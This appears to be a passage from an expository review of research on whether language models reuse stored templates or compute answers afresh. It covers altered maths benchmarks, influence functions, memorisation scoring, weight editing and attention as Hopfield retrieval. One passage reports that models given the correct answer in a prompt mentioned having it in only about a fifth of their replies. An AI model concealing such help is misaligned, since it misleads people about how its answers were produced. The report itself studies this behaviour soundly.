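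To check whether the models were silently correcting supposed typing errors, the team told them that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%. Correcting supposed errors therefore explains some of o1's failures and very few of DeepSeek-R1's.

There are reasons to discount the gap somewhat. The team chose originals that leading models could already solve, so high scores on those were almost guaranteed. The English version of the cars problem is also flawed, because "travel in the opposite directions" is equally true of two cars heading for each other. The team reports that o1 fails on the English wording too, but the translation may be partly responsible. The Chinese wording is clear, though, and 23% is a poor score on problems for children.

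Some of the altered problems have no solution, such as one that asks which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. No model in the paper's main comparison scored above 15% on these problems, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3%. But GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58% when the prompt included both the instruction about literal meaning and one example of an unsolvable problem. The model could evidently recognise many unsolvable problems but treated them as solvable by default. That default is a learned habit far broader than a stored text or formula, and most school exercises would reinforce it.

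The same habit may explain another result from Mirzadeh and colleagues, who added to each question a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On such questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, an early version of o1, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Every number in a school exercise usually has a use, and a pupil who knows this might hesitate too. Even so, the subtraction looks very much like a familiar step used in the wrong place.

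The team also added conditions that do matter, such as a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills in a question about the cost of a phone call. With two extra conditions per question, Gemma2-9B's score dropped to 42%, but o1-preview scored 94%. Extra steps were therefore less of a problem for o1-preview than an irrelevant remark.

The hard variations in Huang and colleagues' benchmark require both a new method and more advanced mathematics, so a lower score could reflect either or both. On these problems, o1-mini's score fell to 78%, and GPT-4o's fell to 39% from 67% on the originals. The team therefore read samples of 20 errors and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning that the model ignored a changed assumption or applied the old technique without checking that it still fitted. These percentages are based on small samples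 and human judgement.

In one of their examples, ten people sit at a round table. The original problem asks for the probability that three of them, chosen at random, sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variation, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The correct answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12, but when the team posed the problem 20 times, it answered correctly in half of the attempts. A fixed lookup would not produce this mix of answers. The old solution and the actual wording both seem to influence the answer, and which one prevails in a given reply seems to vary by chance.

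The team also found very little copying. For most models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard variations repeated the original problem's final answer, and even then the written solutions were almost never identical. If these models had stored something, it was mostly methods for solving problems, which are templates in a broader sense than remembered passages.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the failure on changed conditions persisted through at least one round of replacements. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, gave the altered RoR-Bench problems to ten models, including OpenAI's later o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none got more than 34% right without help. The leading models of autumn 2026 may do better. Rerunning the old problems on them would not settle the question, because the problems and their answers have been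 public for well over a year and newer models may have trained on them.

### Answers and reasoning in the prompt

A model that answers an altered problem as if it were the original may be relying on the original's final answer or on the text of its solution. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by giving models different kinds of help with the altered RoR-Bench problems. Five of the models took every version of the test. They averaged 89% when the prompt included the correct answer, 77% when it included a chain of reasoning that contained the answer, and 58% when the answer in that chain was masked. The average was 46% when every sentence that gave the answer away was removed, and 29% with no help.

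The paper's headline figure is a 26.90-point drop when the answer is masked, but that is the difference between an average over ten models and an average over five. Masking the answer in an otherwise intact chain produces a drop of 19 points, which is the fairer measure and still large.

In another test, the five models were given an answer and reasoning that conflicted. They scored 57% when given the right answer to the altered problem but the reasoning for the original, and 41% when given the right reasoning but the original answer. The gap varied greatly between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% with the right answer and 25% with the right reasoning, while one version of Grok 3 mini scored 55% and 52%.

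Wu and colleagues conclude that the memory of language models is anchored mainly to answers. This conclusion seems to me to go too far, because the answers were in the prompt. The experiment measures how models use a hint, which may have little to do with what they stored in training.

Even after the team cut every sentence that revealed the answer, the chains still raised the average score from 29% to 46%. When the prompt contained the correct answer, the ten models' scores roughly tripled, but the models mentioned having the answer in only about 20% of their replies.

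### Chains of thought outside the training data

Outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial model's training data, so they can't be sure that a problem is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models on an artificial task. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result, as in a chain of thought.

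On combinations from the training data, the models got the whole chain right every time. The team then trained models on every combination except one, moving the first letter to the end twice, and tested them on it. Although these models had practised both operations in other combinations, they reached the correct final answer in only 0.01% of cases, despite writing the intermediate result correctly every time.

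Reversing the order of the operations gave the opposite result. When a model that had only seen the alphabet step first had to do it second, it got every final answer right and every intermediate result wrong. Both orders give the same outcome (APPLE becomes CCYRN), so the model presumably carried on in the order it knew. It wrote a logic chain that led to the correct answer but did not follow the steps the question asked for.

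The models handled changes in length just as poorly. After training on four-letter strings, they failed on strings of three or five letters and tended to add or drop letters to make four. However, fine-tuning (a further round of training) on data in which only about 0.015% was of the unseen kind was enough for a model to generalise quickly.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, meaning the range of material that a model trained on. They support this with a theorem:

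$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test questions, and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the $n$ training examples. $B$ is the largest possible error on one question. $\Delta$ measures how far the test questions differ from the training data, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because it is only an upper limit, it guarantees that a model does well when $\Delta$ is small but does not imply that the model does badly when $\Delta$ is large. With no overlap, the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error, so it excludes no possible error. The case for brittleness therefore depends on the experiments.

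The models trained from scratch in those experiments had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The team also fine-tuned two larger general-purpose models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which showed similar trends. The common objection that the models were small and trained from scratch is therefore only partly right about their size.

A better objection is that the training was narrow. A model that sees only three combinations of two operations is unlikely to learn that operations combine freely, whereas ordinary training text contains many procedures in many combinations. Fine-tuning a larger model on the same narrow material may have the same effect. The team acknowledges that it cannot measure how much a given question differs from a commercial model's training data. Still, the results show that a transformer can produce fluent, orderly steps without having learned a general procedure, and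 that it doesn't automatically adapt to whatever it receives. They don't establish how often this happens in a large model with broad training.

### Games without instructions

Altered problems are by design close to familiar ones, while ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses tasks that are meant to be new. The model plays small games without instructions and has to find out what its moves do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model on the unpublished games, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and in September the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

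The foundation obtained the 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is neutral between companies. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the state of the game, tracks what has happened and passes on its moves. On the same day, the foundation reported 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the text the model works from.

Comparing the 99.9% with the 0.50% from March would mix the effect of a better model with the effect of different software. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Astra's two scores differ by 37 points even though the model was the same, so that gap does not show progress over time either. A harness changes the model's context but not its weights. Some of what looks like a model adapting to an unfamiliar game can therefore come from ordinary software that decides what enters the model's context.

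Even so, a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months makes it hard to argue that leading models can only handle problems they have seen. The scores don't show how the models improved. Developers knew the format of the games after March and could have trained models on similar ones, which would give the models reusable strategies for exploring an unknown game. Those strategies would be templates in the broadest sense.

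### What a correct answer leaves open

A correct answer to a new problem is evidence against verbatim lookup. Searching the training data for matching text makes it easier to establish that the problem is new. But a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, because two models that work differently could both pass every test in this section. One could answer that the cars never meet because it has learned a general procedure for closing gaps. The other could give the same answer because the whole description shifts its activations into a state that favours "never", without any step that represents the gap.

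In *What is AI reasoning?*, a position paper presented at a machine learning conference, Lawrence and Maasch (2026) make a related point about benchmarks. They define reasoning as a process of exact rule application and stress that the process is different from its output. A correct output may come from memorisation, guessing, or cues unrelated to the problem. Not everyone will accept their definition, which would exclude a field that reaches good answers without applying any rule exactly.

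Failures are also ambiguous, because either a stored template or an attractor could produce an old answer to an altered question. Given a question that differs from a famous one by a single word, a model may well settle into the same state and give the same answer. Someone who believes in fields could therefore accept all of the results on changed conditions. But they would have to give up the idea that the model adapts afresh to each input, because an attractor that pulls new questions towards an old answer is itself something the model acquired in training and reuses.

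## Tracing answers to training data and memorised weights

Researchers can sometimes look directly for material a model reuses from its training. A few developers publish their training text, so anyone can search it for the words or patterns in a reply. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also delete some of them and test what the model can no longer do. The results depend heavily on whether "template" means a stored text, a pattern with slots or a learned procedure.

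### Patterns of word classes

Models use some sentence patterns repeatedly, and these are easy to count. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word in a text with its part of speech. They defined a syntactic template as a sequence of these labels that recurs at least a set number of times. For example, the template "determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun" fits both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", although the phrases share only the word "a".

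About 95% of the models' film review summaries contained at least one template of six labels, compared with 38% of texts by people. Most models also used more templates per word than people did, so length doesn't fully explain the gap. In summaries of medical evidence, which people also write to a formula, the figures were much closer, at 88% for models and 83% for people.

To find out where the templates came from, the team used OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. They listed the 50,000 most common six-label sequences in a 10-billion-token sample of that data. The list included 75% of the model's templates but only 34% of randomly chosen non-template sequences. (The abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the comparison group as human-authored text.) Text that fitted the templates was already easier for the model to predict at its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens,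 which suggests that it learned them early in its general training.

The gap between 75% and 34% is less striking than it looks, because a model that had learned ordinary English grammar would probably show a similar one. A template is by definition a sequence that recurs in the model's output, and patterns common in English tend to recur both there and in the training text.

The team also gave OLMo-7B the first 50 tokens of passages that occur often in its training data. The model continued 5.3% of them word for word and 6.4% with the same sequence of parts of speech. One passage in the training data reads "This is shy, redundant and may veer into the quartiers of irritation". The model wrote "This is timid, recursive, and could veer into the quarters of annoyance". A search for the exact words would miss this match, and a reader might well think the sentence was original.

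A model could work out an answer afresh and then express it in a familiar sentence, so stock phrasing doesn't imply stock reasoning. A more worrying possibility is that the form of a question determines the answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same pattern of parts of speech.

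They tested this by fine-tuning models on pairs such as a place and its country, with a different sentence form for each subject area. Every sentence stated only that the two things were related, so the wording gave no other clue to the subject. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got 94% of answers right when the sentence form matched the subject and 40% when the form came from another subject. It still scored 93% when key words in the matching form were swapped for their opposites. But when the team put in random words of the right class, none of the models scored above 28%. The Paris example is therefore not typical of this test, and the models did need a sentence that made some sense.

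The evidence for commercial models is weaker. When asked whether a message was positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% on reworded prompts from what the team counted as the familiar domain and 36% on others. However, the team defined "familiar" by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model that fails a prompt will often fail it again with synonyms substituted, whatever the cause, so this definition accounts for part of the drop. The team also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on this dataset, and it did not test models trained to write out their reasoning. The controlled experiment does show that a model can learn to tie answers to a sentence form if its training data consistently pair them.

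### Which documents influence an answer

A matching passage in the training data doesn't prove that the model relied on it. The direct test would be to train the model again without that passage and see whether the answer changes, but this would be far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

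The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $L(x,\theta)$ is the model's prediction error on document $x$, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how that error would change with a small increase in each weight. The Hessian, $H$, describes how the training error curves around the current weights. Its inverse converts the gradient into the shift in weights that would follow if the document counted slightly more in training. $f$ can be the log-probability of the answer, and $\nabla_\theta f$ is its sensitivity to each weight. The result estimates how much more likely the answer would become.

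Suppose a model had a single weight, with a document gradient of −0.5, a Hessian of 4 and an answer gradient of 2. The influence would be $-2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. It is positive because giving the document more emphasis would raise the weight, which makes the answer more likely. A model with billions of weights has a Hessian with billions of rows and columns, so researchers approximate it.

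In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to rank 5 million training documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 questions about facts, such as the name and height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions, for which it wrote out its steps. The mathematics was simple: sums like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, and equations with one unknown.

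For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents, and the intermediate results usually did not appear in the top 500 either. Instead, the influential documents often demonstrated the method in formulas or computer code.

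A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence answers to other slope questions with different numbers, whereas the models drew on mostly separate documents for different facts. Individual documents also usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. If the models had looked up worked solutions, a few documents with the right numbers should have stood out for each question. These results are good evidence that the models did not take the mathematical answers from stored text.

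The models Ruis and colleagues studied depended on the same documents across slope questions, but this does not show whether they filled in a pattern with slots or used a more general procedure. The formula for a slope, $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$, is a pattern with four slots, and a model that only filled them in would also depend on the same documents for every slope question. Ruis and colleagues accurately call the shared material "procedural knowledge", but the term covers both possibilities. Distinguishing them would require changing a question so that the usual formula no longer fits, as benchmarks with altered problems do.

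The documents were only a sample of the training data, so an exact match could exist outside it. This is less of a concern because the same sample contained the answers to many of the factual questions. The estimates also leave out the attention weights. In a separate check, the team removed the method's highly ranked documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random, so the rankings do capture some causal influence.

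Researchers can also study the effect of training data by choosing what a model is trained on. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on data generated by explicit algorithms significantly improves particular algorithmic reasoning abilities, and that which abilities improve depends on the kind of data. This supports the idea that a model can reuse a procedure from its training data in later tasks.

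### Memorisation one token at a time

Within a single chain of thought, one token might complete a stock phrase while the next depends on a calculation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, therefore score each token separately, with a method called STIM. One of its three scores measures how closely the model's preferences follow the most common continuations in its training data:

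$$\text{STIM}_{\text{local}} = \rho\Big(\{P(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{20},\ \{f(w, x_i)\}_{i=1}^{20}\Big)$$

The $x_i$ are the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point, and $P(x_i)$ is the probability it gives each. The string $w$ is the longest run of words immediately before the chosen token that also comes right before it somewhere in the training data, and $f(w, x_i)$ counts how often $x_i$ follows $w$ there. The symbol $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. The other two scores work the same way but count how often each candidate occurs together with important words in the question or earlier in the answer.

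In one example, a model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It went through the items one by one, then wrongly wrote that pitanga appeared 5 times. The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, while its other two scores were 0.24 and 0.03. "Appearing 5" is a common sequence in the training data, so the model may well have completed a familiar phrase instead of using its own count.

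The team tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on several tasks. It solved 82% of ordinary school maths problems but only 26% after the team introduced larger numbers, decimals or binary notation. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones on ordinary versions of the tasks, but lower scores on the unusual versions. A tendency to follow frequent text seems to help on typical problems and cause errors on unusual ones.

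Li and colleagues' most prominent figure, that local memorisation leads to up to 67% of wrong tokens, needs some care. It means that the local score was the highest of the three for that share of wrong tokens in one task. One score has to be highest, so if the three were interchangeable, each would come out on top about a third of the time. A high score is also only a correlation. Common continuations are often the right ones, and any good predictor of text will favour them. A better measure of the method's value is that, in a faulty step, the token with the highest memorisation score was actually wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. (GPT-4o, not a person, decided which tokens were wrong.)

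In one task, the model had to capitalise book titles. It got 87.5% right when it answered directly but only 26.7% when it first wrote out its steps. Li and colleagues suggest that it could retrieve well-known titles from memory, and that writing out the steps gave it more chances to go wrong.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Anything a model retains from its training documents must be in its weights, most of which are in the feed-forward layers. Geva and colleagues (2021) described these layers as key-value memories. In the sum $\text{FF}(r) = \sum_i m_i v_i$, each detector vector $k_i$ acts as a key, and the vector $v_i$ that the layer adds to the residual stream is its value. For example, one key might match text about the capital of France, and its value might make "Paris" more likely.

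The layer mixes many values at once, so its "memory" need not consist of separate entries that each hold one fact. A key-value pair that responds to one famous sentence holds something like a stored text, but one that responds to thousands of unrelated problems is more plausibly part of a general procedure.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate narrow uses of these weights from broad ones by measuring curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly in a particular direction. For a single memorised passage, some directions have high curvature because a small change stops the model from reciting the passage correctly. These directions differ from passage to passage, so most of them have little effect on anything else.

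For example, if a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for 999 others, its average is 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all thousand texts has an average of 1. Averaging over many texts therefore makes the directions that serve memorised passages look flat, while the directions that the model uses for everything stand out.

The team applied this to a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They ran about 20 million tokens through it and recorded the activations that entered each feed-forward matrix, together with the error gradients on the output side. From these they derived a set of input directions $a_j$ and output directions $u_i$, and rewrote each matrix as

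$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i a_j^{\top}$$

Each term maps one input direction to one output direction with strength $C_{ij}$. The method also estimates the curvature for every pair of directions. The team kept pairs in descending order of curvature until they reached a chosen share of the total curvature, and set all other terms to zero.

To test recitation, the researchers gave the model the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48. The edit suppressed recitation. It matched a rival method on the passages that method had been trained to remove, did much better on other memorised passages, and did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

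Arithmetic and factual recall consistently got worse. The model could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts, and its general logical reasoning held up and sometimes improved. Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised, narrowly used directions in the weights, even when the model has not memorised the particular sum or fact. This is consistent with the "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which worked like an entry in an addition table.

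Arithmetic may also suffer because a slight disturbance can change one digit and make the whole answer wrong, whereas a logic question with only a few possible answers may survive the same disturbance. The team partly answers this objection by reporting that the tasks that activated the deleted components more strongly also lost more performance. The edit also did not change the attention matrices, so a model that could copy a fact from its prompt had an advantage over one that had to recall it. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a model that stores everything in the same way. They suggest that directions range from those used for a few passages to those used for almost any text.

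### Wrong answers built on correct reasoning

Although recitation can disappear while logical reasoning survives, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that memory and reasoning are closely entangled. They trained small transformers on tens of thousands of four-digit additions and gave 5% of them random wrong answers. One example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the correct sum is 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the model could learn these answers only by memorising them.

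The models first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps, they gave the correct sum for almost all of the corrupted examples, although the training data had never contained those sums. They began to memorise the false answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end of training, they reproduced the false answers almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

The team then checked whether a model that had memorised a false answer still computed the true one. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's running vector after each layer into a prediction as if that layer were the last. One layer before the end, the prediction was the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for about a tenth. After the final layer, it was the memorised digit almost every time. The model had apparently done much of the correct addition before replacing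 the result.

A second task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model had to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. For some questions, the training data gave a wrong name as the answer. A model could memorise that name without identifying Drew. But when Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the activations, the model became substantially worse at producing the memorised answers, though the drop was smaller than for correct answers. Recalling the memorised answers therefore depended partly on an intermediate result that wasn't logically necessary.

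The memorised answers also did not behave like entries in a lookup table, where retrieval should fail if part of the key is blocked. Blocking the attention heads that carried the important parts of a question badly damaged correct reasoning but usually had a milder effect on memorised answers. The team concludes that the model spread each memory over several parts of the input and over intermediate results.

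In the addition model, they saw some of this in individual units of the feed-forward layers. One unit was normally active for several groups of sums, including those between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028 = 7564, its activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, and this drop helped the model output the false answer 6108. The unit behaved broadly the same on other sums. When the team copied activations from the earlier version of the model into the later one, the false answers largely disappeared, but ordinary addition still worked.

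This result is compatible with the curvature experiment because reasoning could survive the removal of memorised answers, even though those answers depended on the machinery for reasoning. But the models had only four or eight layers and learned a single task from scratch. The wrong answers were random, unlike a quotation or a fact, so they may not be typical of what large models memorise.

This case is a problem for both parts of the claim that AI systems use neither templates nor logic chains. The false answer is stored, since the model could not have obtained it any other way. The model also computes intermediate results before reaching that answer, without writing them down. It does not store each memory in a separate place, which may be part of what people mean when they call a model a field.

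### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

A much simpler account would place reasoning and memory at opposite ends of a single line. Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report that one direction in a model's activations separates inputs that call for reasoning from inputs that call for memory. Other researchers have since used such a direction as a fixed guide while training a model to reason.

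Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether the direction stays the same during such training. He used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with 200 mathematical problems and 200 factual questions. At each layer, he subtracted the average activations for factual questions from the average for mathematical ones:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{maths}} - \bar{h}_{\text{facts}}$$

A question's position along $d$ then indicates which group it belongs to. At the best layer, this position separated the groups almost perfectly. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mathematical problem scores higher than a randomly chosen factual question, was 1.00. A classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions of the activations did no better.

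Nabi then repeated the measurement on a publicly available version of the model further trained on school maths problems. A direction calculated from the new activations again separated the groups perfectly, but it differed from the original. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.453 across the layers.

This challenges the assumption that one can measure the direction once and rely on it after further training. As Nabi says, it does not contradict the finding that a single direction can separate the two groups. It also only partly undermines the assumption, because the old and new directions are still considerably alike. Their cosine is 0.453, while two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. Nabi tested each direction on its own version of the model, so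 the results don't show how well the old direction would still sort questions in the new model.

A more basic problem with reading $d$ as a direction for reasoning is that it may mostly reflect vocabulary, which differs between mathematical problems and trivia questions. A classifier that used only the words in the questions, without the model, reached an AUROC of 0.991. The labels also describe the type of question, not how the model answered it. A model could recall the solution to a maths problem from its training data, or infer a fact that it had not memorised. Nabi acknowledges both points and makes no causal claim.

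### Which "templates" the evidence supports

The claim that language models contain "no stored text" is false in general, because researchers can make models recite training passages word for word. It is much more defensible as a claim about how models answer simple mathematical questions. The training documents that most influenced those answers usually did not contain them, so a user who says that the model did not look up the answer is probably right.

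The evidence that models use patterns with slots is mixed. Models clearly reuse patterns of word classes when they write, and fine-tuning can make their answers depend on such patterns. Whether they solve problems by filling in slots seems to vary with the model and the task, and none of the methods here settles the question for a leading model of 2026. Most of the detailed work used small or mid-sized open models.

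The evidence is strongest for learned procedures. Models draw on training documents that demonstrate a method and apply it to numbers that may not appear in those documents. Anyone who denies that models have templates in this sense would have to explain why the same documents influence answers to many slope questions.

A procedure spread over millions of weights is still stored and reused, so distributed storage does not support the claim that a model reasons without stored templates. A field theory that treats attractors as stored patterns is consistent with this, but it needs evidence that the model's activations settle into those attractors.

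## Measuring the geometry of activations

In a Hopfield network, which John Hopfield presented in 1982, the attractors are stored patterns, or very nearly. When the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, it moves towards the complete version. In effect, each pattern is the bottom of a valley, and the network's state moves downhill. Attention in a transformer has the same form as one update of a modern version of this network, and this correspondence probably gives "field" its strongest scientific sense.

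### Attention as retrieval from a memory

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, worked this out for networks whose states vary continuously. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ be the stored patterns, $X$ the matrix that has them as columns, and $\xi$ the current state. The height of the landscape at $\xi$ is its energy:

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_i^{\top}\xi} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\top}\xi + \text{constant}$$

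The first term is low when the state lines up with a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ sets the sharpness, meaning how strongly the best match outweighs the others. The slope of this landscape is

$$\nabla E(\xi) = \xi - X\operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$$

so a downhill step of size one leads to

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \xi - \nabla E(\xi) = X\operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$$

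The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, with weights that depend on how well each pattern matches the old state. Ramsauer and colleagues derive the same rule in a way that also guarantees that the energy never rises. They replace the first term of the energy with its tangent at the current state, which lies on or above that term everywhere, and move to the minimum of the resulting function.

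To get attention, we apply the update to several states at once. These states, called queries, are the rows of $Q$, and the stored patterns are the rows of $K$. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the update becomes $\operatorname{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,K$. Multiplying by one more matrix turns the final $K$ into $V$, which gives the attention formula.

To see the effect of the sharpness $\beta$, suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query is (0.8, 0.2). The match scores are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying them by $\beta$ and applying softmax turns them into shares. With these patterns, the new state equals the shares.

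| Sharpness | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.86, 0.14) | (0.93, 0.07) |
| 10 | (0.998, 0.002) | (0.99995, 0.00005) |

At a sharpness of 10, a single update retrieves the first pattern almost exactly. At 1, the network blends the two patterns, and further updates lead to their average, whatever the query was. In this example, there is an attractor near each stored pattern only when the sharpness is above 2. ml-jku's *hopfield layers*, a blog post about the paper, shows the same effect with pictures. At a sharpness of 8, the network restores a partly hidden cartoon portrait, and at 0.5 it returns several stored pictures superimposed.

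A network can therefore have both a field and templates. At high sharpness, this network has a continuous state that settles into an attractor, and the attractor is practically a stored pattern. Showing that a language model works this way would establish that it has both. At low sharpness, the attractor matches no single stored pattern, which fits the idea of reasoning without templates better, although it is still a mixture of stored patterns.

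### Where the match with a trained transformer stops

Attention exactly matches a Hopfield network only under conditions that trained models don't meet. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states the match for a single attention head whose projection matrices change nothing. In a real head, learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values separately, so the head can match one thing and return another, whereas a Hopfield network returns the pattern it matched. For the question about dreps, the head might find the position of "green" by one property and copy a different one.

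The proof of convergence also assumes that the network repeats the same update on the same patterns. A transformer applies each attention layer only once, and the next layer has different matrices and keys, so its energy landscape is different too. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated, but this result applies within a single layer. It doesn't show that a model's state settles as it passes through dozens of layers, let alone over a long conversation.

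The most important point for claims about templates is that the stored patterns in attention are the keys, which the model computes from the current text, so the "memory" that attention searches is the conversation. The feed-forward sum looks similar and does use vectors learned in training. But it usually has no softmax, so a larger weight on one detector doesn't reduce the weights on the others, and the energy argument doesn't apply.

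Ramsauer and colleagues looked at trained models, including BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. For each attention head, they counted how many tokens made up 90% of the attention. In a text of 128 tokens, a head with a typical count above 64 would be in their broadest class, and one with a count of 4 or less would be in the narrowest. Very broad averaging was common in the lower layers, the middle layers had many broad and many narrow heads, and heads in the last layers mostly attended to medium-sized groups of tokens. Most heads were thus blending several patterns. These counts measure how widely the heads spread their attention, which a head can do without having an attractor in any practical sense.

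### A curve that counts characters

The best evidence for continuous structure in a large commercial model comes from a study of how a model predicts line breaks. Much text on the internet has lines of fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to determine whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens, with no indication of how many characters they contain. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model whose addition researchers had traced earlier, solves this problem. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks with high probability.

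The team averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation between the 150 averages. In those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve with neighbouring counts next to each other. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would require very long vectors or put neighbouring counts too close together, and a separate dimension for each count, which would be wasteful.

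Attention heads in the model's first layers estimate the current line's character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters each, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a small offset, which makes them respond when the end of the line is near. Several such heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters left. Near the end of the network, the model combines that estimate with the length of the word it predicts next. The two quantities lie in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary does fairly well at separating words that fit on the line from words that don't.

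This is continuous computation in a clear sense, and "field" is a defensible word for it. It is also a silent logic chain, with intermediate results for the count, the width and the space left, and a learned procedure that works for any line width in the test. The computation can also be described in discrete terms. The team found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, and the two or three active ones are enough to locate a point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the features as two views of the same object.

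The procedure can carry over from one kind of text to another where it doesn't fit, much as a template would. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a sensible place to start counting. When the team inserted them into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended to them and the model got worse at predicting a line break. Most of the other 179 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

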